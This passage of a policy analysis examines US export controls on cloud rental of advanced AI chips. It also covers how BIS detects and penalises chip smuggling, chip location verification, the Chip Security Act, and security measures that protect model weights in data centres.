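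Katten also found an apparent contradiction. The operative text excludes recommender systems, but the introduction to the rule suggests that data centres serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. BIS should correct one or the other. Until it does, Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

### A separate test for sites with one main customer

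The November rule also gives BIS's new reading of the October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in a restricted country. According to BIS, chips are "for" a restricted company if it buys them directly or indirectly, or if it is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, meaning it has more than 50% of the total computing power.

This test measures a share of the site, while section 744.24 measures an absolute amount, so the results can be quite different for small and large data centres.

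| H100s at the site | H100s a restricted customer uses | Above 12 million TPP? | More than 50% of the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 800 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows why the older control still matters. A customer with 600 chips is below the new threshold, but a site that devotes most of its capacity to one Chinese company exists largely for that company's benefit. Without the 50% test, the company could have a series of small data centres built for it, each with up to 757 H100s, and use all the chips.

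The third row shows the opposite gap, which the new control fills. A Chinese company renting 800 chips in a 10,000-chip data centre is a minor customer by share, but 800 chips are a lot of computing power. Before November, a very large provider could have served several such customers without any of them becoming the primary user.

How the 50% threshold applies is less clear when some of a site's chips are idle. Suppose a restricted customer rents 300 of 1,000 chips and the other 700 are idle. The customer has 30% of the capacity but does all of the computing. BIS's wording refers to the data centre's "computing capacity", which suggests that the customer is below the threshold. But a provider that kept 700 chips idle for several months just to stay below it would probably attract attention.

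BIS maintains that the control has always had this meaning and invites companies to disclose past violations voluntarily. The National Law Review objects to this retroactive reading, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026) still describes the older rules as arguably not preventing remote access.

### Licences for particular countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS believes there is a high risk that chips in these countries will be diverted to users who may not lawfully have them. The requirement applies even if the data centre has no restricted customers. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

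If the neocloud has its headquarters in London and wants to open a site in Malaysia, its supplier needs a licence for the chips, even if every customer is British. BIS will consider how well Malaysia enforces its own export controls and how closely it cooperates with the United States. If the neocloud or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Texas, the supplier doesn't need this licence, but it has to send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

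This gives American providers a considerable advantage over local and European competitors. BIS can put more pressure on a company headquartered in Texas, which may justify some difference in treatment, but the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of how carefully it checks customers. The American neocloud's supplier can skip the country licence, but it still has to ask who will use the chips because the neocloud remains subject to section 744.24.

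BIS also says it will monitor which countries tolerate evasion of the rule, and that it may respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. These measures could persuade a government to police its own data centres, but they could also harm lawful businesses throughout a country because of the behaviour of a few providers.

#### The position of the United Arab Emirates

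Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations with a new licence requirement, with an exception for deals involving only preapproved entities, but the rule's official summary names only the other five countries. The difference probably comes from how the rule covers the UAE. According to A&O Shearman, the rule restores an earlier licence requirement for three groups of countries and adds the UAE to the extent that a separate July 2026 rule on favourable treatment for the UAE would otherwise require a licence.

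The UAE is therefore covered, but it is not one of the five countries that BIS singled out over diversion. According to A&O Shearman, BIS will consider applications for those five case by case but will presume approval for the UAE. The UAE was already on the list of countries that needed licences in October 2023, so the requirement is not entirely new.

### Why data centres in the United States fall outside the rule

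Section 744.24 covers exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. Moving a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. The National Law Review also points out that the rule's note refers to "foreign" data centres and its introduction refers to data centres outside the United States. A restricted customer could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this control, though another law, such as a sanctions order, might still prohibit the rental.

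A data centre in Virginia is less worrying in some ways, because American investigators can demand its records, courts can order it to stop, and nobody is likely to smuggle its chips to China. But BIS also wants to stop embargoed countries' companies from training advanced models, and a model trained in Virginia would be just as useful to them as one trained in Malaysia.

The rule may make the American site more attractive. If a licence for Malaysia takes months and BIS might refuse it, a Chinese company has a reason to try Virginia first. No federal law requires the provider there to find out who owns the company, because the 2024 proposal for checks on foreign customers appears to have stalled. If American providers had to identify their customers, the government would at least know how often this happens. If Congress then wanted to restrict the rentals, it could pass a law that does so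 explicitly.

### Whether the rule is worth its cost

BIS calls the rule a logical extension of the controls on physical shipments, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS worries that advanced computing power could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances. Holland & Knight notes that both parties in Congress have been paying more attention to remote access.

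The comparison with shipments is persuasive because a rented H100 is nearly as useful for training a model as one on site. A control on sales that ignores rentals therefore mostly changes where the chips are. It also gives Chinese companies a reason to pay for data centres in other countries.

The main objections are that compliance is burdensome and uncertain. Holland & Knight expects significant new costs throughout the supply chain, from chip designers to cloud providers. Katten warns that opaque resellers and China-controlled affiliates can create a licence requirement even for a site in an allied country, and advises lenders to examine a data centre's customers before financing it. A European provider with a handful of small Chinese customers might find it easier to drop them than to prove they are below the threshold. This would reduce the risk of a violation but also turn away customers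 BIS has no reason to exclude.

BIS may resolve this uncertainty after taking comments, which it is accepting for 60 days after publication. It could define what counts as a significant volume, explain how to count several customers together and settle the conflict over recommender systems. Greenberg Traurig gives the comment deadline as 18 January 2027 and the National Law Review gives it as 19 January, probably because the 18th is a federal holiday. The 90-day transition ends about a month later, so some data centres may have to decide how to comply before BIS settles these questions.

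Another possible objection is that foreign data centres will stop buying American chips. BIS partly anticipated this in its May 2025 guidance, which warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks violating American export law. A provider that replaces its H100s with Ascends to avoid this control may therefore break a different American rule. How well the control works still depends on Nvidia and AMD chips remaining much better than the alternatives, or at least easier to obtain in large numbers.

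Despite these problems, export controls are the right main instrument for keeping chips from restricted customers. A provider gains nothing from turning away a Chinese developer that can pay, so competition would push providers to abandon voluntary limits. Liability would hardly help either, because if the developer's model eventually strengthens an army, no individual victim can trace the damage to a neocloud in Malaysia. Congress can't easily regulate that neocloud directly, but the neocloud needs American chips and will need newer ones in a few years, so export controls give the US leverage over it.

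The control's main weakness is that it applies to each data centre separately. BIS could improve it by adding up what different providers supply to the same customer, perhaps using the twice-yearly reports that Avellar and Grunewald proposed. Under the present rule, if ten data centres each supply 757 H100s to companies with the same Chinese parent, each operator can truthfully tell its supplier that its data centre is below the threshold. Ten reports of such supplies to companies with the same parent would be difficult to overlook.

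## Detecting and punishing export-control violations

Chip smugglers don't apply for licences, so export controls depend on BIS discovering violations and penalizing them heavily. Smuggled chips are missing from where they should be, but chips rented to a prohibited customer remain at their documented location, so only the provider's customer records can reveal the violation.

### How BIS finds out

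Paperwork is the cheapest evidence to collect. A company applying for a licence tells BIS what it wants to send, how much and to whom. Before a shipment leaves, the exporter or its freight forwarder also files the details electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can read the filing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest matching these filings with invoices, air waybills and warehouse records for a random sample of chips. BIS already has the legal power to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so.

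Each resale makes chips harder to trace. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server makers or large distributors to small resellers around the world. Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does later unless it has "knowledge" of the reseller's plans. The foreign reseller is itself liable, but BIS may need another government's help to inspect its records. Even accurate records show only what a data centre has received over the years, not what is still there. BIS requires inventory logs only from certain preapproved data centres.

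BIS can also send officers to do an end-use check, in which they inspect the chips, compare serial numbers with the export records and question the staff. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits highly effective but too labour-intensive to be routine. A video tour is cheaper but easier to fake. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest having a buyer return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a buyer will struggle to do if the chips are already in China.

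Tips from rivals, former employees and foreign officials can direct BIS to the right site. Companies may also report themselves, usually in the hope of a smaller fine. This helps BIS learn about mistakes by firms that plan to stay in business, but smugglers have little reason to report themselves.

BIS has few people for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 to cover all its duties, and in recent years it has had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. If twelve officers each visited one site a week, they would make about 600 visits a year, and chips are only one of many goods they check. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald expect BIS to remain short of resources even if Congress approves that amount, so they want exporters and accredited auditors to do much of the checking.

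### What a fine can deter

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil fine for each violation is about $374,000 (the figure set in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large chip deal, the second figure is the one that matters. If a deal is worth *V* and the profit margin is 30%, the deterrence condition for the fine alone becomes

$$\text{probability of detection} \times 2V > 0.30V$$

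which means the probability has to exceed 15%. On the neocloud's $4.3 million order for 1,000 H100s, the profit would be $1.3 million and the maximum fine $8.6 million, so the neocloud would come out ahead on average if BIS caught fewer than about one such deal in seven.

That calculation assumes that BIS always imposes the maximum fine and that the chips would otherwise earn and cost nothing. The table shows how the required probability changes with the extra profit from the unlawful deal and the size of the fine.

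| Extra profit, as a share of the deal | Fine of twice the value | Fine equal to the value | Fine of half the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| 90% | 45% | 90% | Fine alone cannot deter |

The top row is closer to a chip shortage and the bottom row to a glut. Few people would expect BIS to catch 45% of violations.

For rentals, the size of the fine depends heavily on which transaction BIS counts. The November 2026 rule treats a change of customer as a transfer of the chips. If that let BIS base the fine on the value of the hardware, 1,000 H100s at an illustrative $30,000 each would expose the neocloud to a $60 million fine, and a detection rate of just over 2% would be enough to deter violations. A company would surely object that it sold no chips, and a court might agree.

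#### Sanctions other than fines

BIS can also deny a company export privileges, which cuts it off from American goods, or put a foreign company on the Entity List. For a growing neocloud, losing its chip supply could cost far more than a fine. If the company would lose $20 million in future profit on top of paying the $8.6 million, the detection rate needed to deter the rental falls from 15% to about 4.5%.

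A reseller that exists for one deal has no future profit to lose and can start again under another name. In September 2025, BIS tried to address part of this problem by automatically extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, although a new company with different owners on paper would still escape them. BIS then suspended the change for a year. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the change was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

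BIS can impose civil penalties, but only the Justice Department can prosecute. Each wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. Prison deters people who would let a shell company go bankrupt to avoid a fine, but only if prosecutors can reach them. If a suspect lives abroad, prosecutors need another country to extradite him, and China is unlikely to hand over its own citizens for selling chips to Chinese companies.

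### Smuggled chips in court

A Texas case ended in convictions when Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false paperwork that hid what the goods were and where they were going.

Prosecutors have alleged other large violations. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on preventing chip trafficking, summarises two cases from California. In August 2025, federal prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending controlled Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, starting in October 2022. On 1 October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China, also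 through Singapore and Malaysia, under false end-user documents. That amount is over one and a half times BIS's 2025 budget.

In both California cases, investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. During such a delay, a chip can be used to train models, and a conviction does not recover it.

A third set of charges suggests that site visits can fail too. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the defendants allegedly filled the site with non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped, using the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Checking the stickers alone would not have exposed the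 replicas, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend switching the machines on.

Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that, according to the Commerce and Justice departments, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over smuggling the departments value in the billions of dollars. It also reports the Commerce Department's claim that fines in export-control cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. That increase covers all kinds of goods, and a few very large settlements could explain most of it. Neither figure measures how many smugglers were not caught.

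### Megaspeed and the rented chips

The best-known case involving rented capacity, that of Megaspeed, has produced no charges. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's technology, according to a 2025 New York Times report. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the company is suspected of helping Chinese companies use advanced chips through data centres abroad. The authorities are also examining whether anyone diverted chips to China.

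MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, officers visited the company with Singaporean authorities and interviewed an executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Senator Maria Cantwell complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had delayed restricting Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

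If chips are missing, the case is about smuggling. Investigators have a harder task if the chips are all in their racks but Chinese customers were using them. They need to know who the customers were, who owned those customers and how much capacity each one had. They also need a rule that made this use unlawful at the time.

Chinese companies have openly relied on the second arrangement. Cantwell's letter cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Most lawyers would have considered such a rental lawful before November 2026, or at least not clearly unlawful, so these reports alone are not evidence of evasion. A rental becomes evasion if, for example, the customer hides its Chinese parent behind a front company to get round a licence requirement.

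Some planned rentals are also large. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* relays a New York Times report that A201, a Malaysian data centre, is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, mainly to supply a Chinese technology company. At $60,000 per chip, even $200 million would buy about 3,300 chips. If they were B200s, their combined performance would be ten times the new threshold. The operator can still apply for a licence, and could lawfully serve the customer if it received one.

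### How many chips get through

All estimates of chip smuggling are indirect because nobody counts smuggled chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They combined reports of individual smuggling operations with other indirect evidence. The top of their range is more than ten times the bottom, and this kind of evidence doesn't allow much more precision.

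*5G CATS* cites a later estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At prices of $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, that would be roughly 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year at the same pace. This is well within the earlier range, but it is weak confirmation because one quarter may not be typical and the two estimates may rely on some of the same reports.

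These figures give a rough sense of whether detection could reach 15%. If smugglers had moved $1 billion worth of chips every quarter for four years, the total would be $16 billion, and 15% of that is $2.4 billion. The "billions" in the six federal investigations could be more or less than this. But charges may not lead to penalties, and the $16 billion is extrapolated from one quarter and excludes rentals, so these figures are too weak a basis for concluding that fines alone are enough.

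### Whether BIS may regulate a rental

The remote-access rule may also face a challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act authorises BIS to regulate *items* under US jurisdiction when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Renting out computing power is a service, and BIS placed it outside the regulations in its 2009 opinion.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it did not already have the power the bill would grant. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026 by an overwhelming majority. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department require licences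 for remote access to controlled equipment when the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. As of late November, only the House had passed it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can answer that the rule controls chips, which are plainly items, and that rentals matter only in deciding whether a shipment needs a licence. BIS has long restricted goods according to their end use, and its regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use or end user. As for the bill, an agency may want Congress to settle a doubtful point without conceding that point, and a bill that only one chamber has passed is poor evidence of what an older statute means.

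BIS's argument is strongest for new shipments. If a server maker sends 1,000 H100s to Malaysia knowing that a Chinese company will use them, there is an export, an item and a known end use. The argument is weaker when a data centre already owns the chips and signs a new customer, because the same operator still runs the same machines in the same building.

The argument is weakest for existing customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained how the 90-day deadline for these customers fits with a prohibition that depends on a transaction. If a data centre keeps serving a Chinese company it has served since 2024, it is hard to say what it has exported or transferred. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. BIS can refuse to license new chips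 without proving that the existing rental broke the law, which may be why it threatens such data centres with restrictions on future exports.

Companies may wait a long time for a court to rule on the question. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual requirement to take comments before a rule takes effect, and from the ordinary procedure for judicial review of agency decisions. A court might therefore not consider the question until a company contests a penalty, and few companies that depend on BIS for licences will want to be the first to do so.

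Congress could settle most of this for the future. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added provisions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, a bill mainly about chip sales to China. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it.

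### Whether rentals were already unlawful

BIS claims that the October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in a restricted country always covered data centres used mainly by such a company. A new statute would not settle whether the control covered them in the past.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed all along unnoticed. Providers had little reason to suspect it, since the 2023 text did not mention rentals and BIS was still asking for comments on them. American courts can refuse to uphold a penalty when a company had no fair warning that its conduct was forbidden, and a provider accused over a 2024 rental would raise that defence.

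BIS still has a reasonable case for some sites. Suppose a Chinese company commissions a data centre in Malaysia, chooses the chips, pays for them through a long contract and uses all of them. In ordinary English those chips are "for" that company, whoever holds the title. A narrower reading would have let the company avoid the control by renting the chips instead of buying them.

The case is much weaker for a site that bought 1,000 chips for general use and later found that one Chinese customer was using 510 of them. The phrase "for an entity" does not suggest a 50% threshold. For the years before November 2026, BIS should pursue only dedicated sites, and it should publish that policy. Currently, a provider that accepts BIS's invitation to disclose a doubtful rental may be admitting to a violation that a court would not recognise, while one that stays silent risks its future chip supply.

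### Checking where a chip is

Much of the evidence in smuggling cases comes from documents and stickers, which people can forge. Location verification would ask the chip instead. A trusted "landmark" server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply sets a limit on the distance:

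$$\text{maximum distance} = \frac{\text{speed of light} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

If a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets its reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back and light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and relaying the signal through Malaysia would only make it slower. The replicas in the Super Micro allegations had no working chips, so they could not have replied at all.

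A quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. A slow reply may mean that the chip is in China or that the network is busy, so investigators should treat it as a reason to look further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the method as having relatively low precision. A radius of 600 kilometres around a server in Singapore excludes China, but the same radius around Hanoi includes a good part of southern China. More servers and faster replies narrow the area, though not to a particular building.

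The security of the key matters more than the timing. Someone who extracted it could send a chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling older, vulnerable firmware is probably not secure enough, so reliable checks might need new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more optimistic about the near term, noting that H100s already have secure hardware that could sign the replies. It cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining several dozen landmark servers over several years would cost less than $1 million. The two assessments are compatible if the aim is to catch ordinary smugglers and not a state that can take chips apart in a laboratory.

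Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method also reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone installs them. BIS would discover a problem only when a buyer failed to connect the chips by an agreed date.

Location checks also don't help with rentals. If Megaspeed's chips were in their declared data centres the whole time, they would have passed every check, no matter who was using them.

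#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use some method of this kind. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad within a year of enactment, using techniques that were feasible when the act became law. The department could choose remote location checks or settle for periodic inspections at the customer's site.

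Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Super Micro allegations suggest this is a serious problem. The department could fix it by requiring short-notice visits, or by choosing signed location checks and reserving visits for chips that don't respond.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia representatives telling him that of course they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

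The association is right that nobody has publicly shown the method working on very large numbers of chips against people trying to defeat it. But the claim that it is infeasible became harder to defend on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can track where its processors are. The announcement is evidence that tracking can work when the customer cooperates, which a smuggler would be less likely to do.

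The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final defence package, with few changes. Both chambers still have to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. The Commerce Department would then have up to a year to impose the requirement, so chips could still be exported without a tracking mechanism until late 2027.

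## Securing data centres and the models in them

A company that can't lawfully rent advanced chips could get much of what it wanted by stealing a model that someone else trained on them. The valuable part of a model is its weights. A trillion weights may have cost over $100 million to train, but at one byte each they take up only a terabyte. A thief could fit them on a cheap portable drive or copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes.

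### What the provider protects

A provider's security starts with the building. Someone who reaches the server racks could remove a drive or plug in a device, so providers use guards, badges and cameras, and they record who enters.

The provider also has to keep its customers' programs and data separate. Customers often run their programs in *containers*, packages that share one machine but shouldn't be able to access each other. In a container escape, a malicious program gets out of its container and may take over the whole machine and reach other customers' data. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, an Atlantic Council brief (Brackett, 2026), cites a flaw of this kind that the security company Wiz found in Nvidia's Container Toolkit in July 2025. Many clouds use the same toolkit, so switching providers would not necessarily have protected a customer.

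Firmware is the low-level software built into chips and servers. It runs beneath the operating system, so ordinary security software may not detect changes to it, and those changes can remain after the provider wipes the drives. This is a particular risk when a bare-metal machine passes from one customer to the next, so the provider should check and restore the firmware in between.

Stored weights need encryption and strict limits on who can read them. But chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them, so encrypting the stored copy doesn't protect the running one. Confidential computing can partly protect the running copy by hiding it even from the provider's staff.

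The customer is responsible for the rest. If an engineer at an AI company posts a password online and a thief logs in with it, the provider's defences may all have worked as designed. The industry calls this arrangement *shared responsibility*, and the split depends on what the customer rents.

| What needs protecting | Virtual machines | Bare metal | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and entry | Provider | Provider | Landlord |
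| Separation between customers | Provider | Provider | Landlord separates tenants; each tenant separates its own customers |
| Firmware | Provider | Provider, before each rental | Tenant |
| Operating system | Customer | Customer | Tenant |
| Accounts, passwords and keys | Customer | Customer | Tenant and its customers |

### What customers will pay for

A developer has good reason to pay for security, because a rival that stole its model could sell the same service without the cost of training. Hardly any customer, by contrast, would pay a provider to report workloads or turn away a Chinese customer.

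The theft of an advanced model can harm others besides its developer. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that placing advanced models abroad increases the risk of theft, even when the recipient is an approved company in an allied country. It cited government assessments that such models could support cyberattacks and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

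An invented example shows how much these wider losses matter. As in the earlier example of regulation and liability, a provider that spends *x* million dollars cuts the chance of harm, here the theft of a model, to 1/(1 + *x*). If it takes losses of *h* million dollars into account, it minimises

$$x + \frac{h}{1+x}$$

and therefore spends √*h* − 1. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $300 million.

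| Losses the provider considers | Spending on security | Chance of theft | Spending plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million, because the contract caps what it owes | $4 million | 20% | $84 million |
| $100 million, the developer's whole loss | $9 million | 10% | $49 million |
| $400 million, everyone's loss | $19 million | 5% | $39 million |

With these numbers, a better contract achieves more than three-quarters of the possible improvement without any new law. But if the model were more dangerous, with a total harm of $2.5 billion, a contract covering the developer's whole loss would still leave society $160 million worse off than ideal spending would.

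Developers also keep copies of a model at several sites to serve users in different places. If ten sites each have an independent 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6%. A thief needs only one copy, so one neocloud with weak security can undo much of the protection that the other providers have paid for.

### What an auditor tests

A customer that can't inspect a data centre can ask for a certificate from an auditor who has. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary list of security measures for AI services. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) explain how to audit a cloud company against that list.

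Much of the audit consists of examining documents, records and samples, and interviewing staff. The auditor checks that the building has suitable barriers and that its entry logs show who went where and when. The auditor also looks for evidence that the provider regularly tests the separation between customers and would notice if one customer accessed another's data.

The auditor tests a few things directly, such as whether customer interfaces require a login and limit the rate of requests. The matrix also requires the provider to have independent outside experts periodically try to break in, which is known as penetration testing. The auditor checks that process, reads the reports and confirms that the provider acted on the findings, but doesn't repeat the tests.

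A good audit is therefore strong evidence that a provider has a security programme, but weaker evidence that the programme would stop a capable attacker. The result also depends on how hard the hired experts tried to break in and what they were allowed to attack. A provider could hire a team that won't try hard, or let it attack the public website but not the machines that hold the weights, although a competent auditor should question such a narrow test.

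Providers have to compute a digital fingerprint of each stored model at least once a year, and whenever it changes hands, to detect unauthorised changes. This control has a similar limit: it would detect tampering with the weights but not copying, which leaves the fingerprint unchanged.

The matrix is more useful for settling who does what. The provider has to mark every control as its own, its customer's or a supplier's, and review that division at least once a year. A neocloud that rents space in Malaysia, for instance, should find out whether its landlord or its own staff watch the loading dock. The provider also has to tell customers which jobs are theirs, such as managing access rights.

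The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use their own judgement. They will need it for the control on logging model outputs, because the instructions for that control are about synchronising clocks, apparently by mistake.

A contract can make these promises binding. Under the matrix, agreements should cover security requirements, incident communication and a right to audit. A developer renting 20,000 chips can negotiate such terms and send its own experts to test the site's security by attacking it, but a start-up renting ten chips will probably have to accept whatever the provider offers. A neocloud that never seeks certification loses only the customers who ask for it, and there may be few of them when chips are scarce.

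### Flaws that customers never hear about

Customers can pay for better security only if they can tell which providers have it, and providers reveal little. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, it usually gets a public number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that users know to install the fix. In a cloud service, the provider can often fix the flaw without customers doing anything. Brackett finds that providers don't comprehensively disclose such flaws, even though a US government review board recommended that they do so after hackers compromised Microsoft's Exchange Online in 2023.

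Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in their clouds. That is an improvement, but each company decides what counts as critical. A flaw without a CVE number can't enter the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The catalogue helps security teams decide what to fix first because it is much smaller than the main national database, with 1,551 entries in March 2026 compared with 339,010.

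Brackett cites Oracle's communications about a security incident in 2025 to show that, when no rule requires openness, companies can refuse to acknowledge incidents or to be frank with their customers. Her brief gives no details of what Oracle withheld, so the example is better evidence that providers have no duty to be open than of how often they behave this way.

Cloud providers pay outsiders to find security flaws. Google's cloud programme awarded about $3.6 million in the year before the brief appeared. But these programmes are voluntary and separate, and nobody systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud also exists in another. It may well do, because companies often build on the same open-source software.

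This makes immediate publication risky. Once a provider has repaired a flaw, publishing a description of it does little harm to that provider's customers but could show attackers where to look in a rival's cloud. Providers should therefore warn one another first and publish after a fixed delay. American companies may hesitate even to warn one another, because the law that protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about threats lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it only until September 2026.

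The review board could have investigated more cases, but the government dissolved it in early 2025. Brackett wants Congress to bring it back with the power to demand evidence. She also wants the White House's cyber office to organise the collection of data on cloud flaws. Both proposals seem sensible, although the second would depend on what providers chose to submit unless a law required them to report flaws.

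### The security conditions of the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly planned to use its control over chips to improve security. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have approved some companies as *validated end users*, which could receive advanced chips for their data centres without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they had to meet a long list of security conditions:

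- **Sites.** Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed a guard patrol at all hours, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- **Systems.** Each data centre had to meet the standard for the most sensitive unclassified US government data in the cloud, known as FedRAMP High, along with nine additional controls. It also needed ways to detect and defeat tampering.
- **Staff.** Companies had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government or military. They also needed a programme to detect insider threats.
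- **Weights.** The most advanced closed models had to be on devices that no other organisation used.

An outside assessor had to confirm every year that the site met the standard for its systems. Only firms that had already certified a cloud provider at FedRAMP High could carry out the assessment, and BIS could see the results. A company that broke the conditions could lose its approved status worldwide and its access to chips, which was a more serious threat than losing a certificate.

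One condition limited how fast information could leave. A company had to work out what rate of output each route to the weights legitimately needed, then monitor the route and block anything above that rate. If the permitted rate would still let somebody extract the weights within six months, the route had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that only answers users' questions.

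For a one-terabyte model, the six-month limit works out at

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{15{,}768{,}000\ \text{seconds}} \approx 63{,}000\ \text{bytes per second}$$

A popular chatbot easily exceeds 63,000 bytes a second. If 10,000 people each receive 200 bytes of text a second, the service sends out 2 million bytes a second, enough to carry the whole model in six days. The company couldn't slow the chatbot to 63,000 bytes a second without ruining it, so it would have had to make sure that the interface could send only answers. An engineer's file-transfer link doesn't need to run at full speed all day, so a strict limit there would have caused little disruption and stopped the 13-minute theft.

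BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, before the conditions on sites, systems, staff and weights were due to apply on 15 January 2026. The rule therefore never required any provider to meet them, and there is no evidence of how well they would have worked. The United States lost a public standard for protecting weights, with an annual outside check and a penalty that a growing company would fear. BIS can still write similar conditions into individual licences, but providers would then learn the requirements through separate negotiations.

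Even if the conditions had been in force, they would not have covered a neocloud that built all its data centres in Virginia, although it might have stored the same model.

### NIS2 in the European Union

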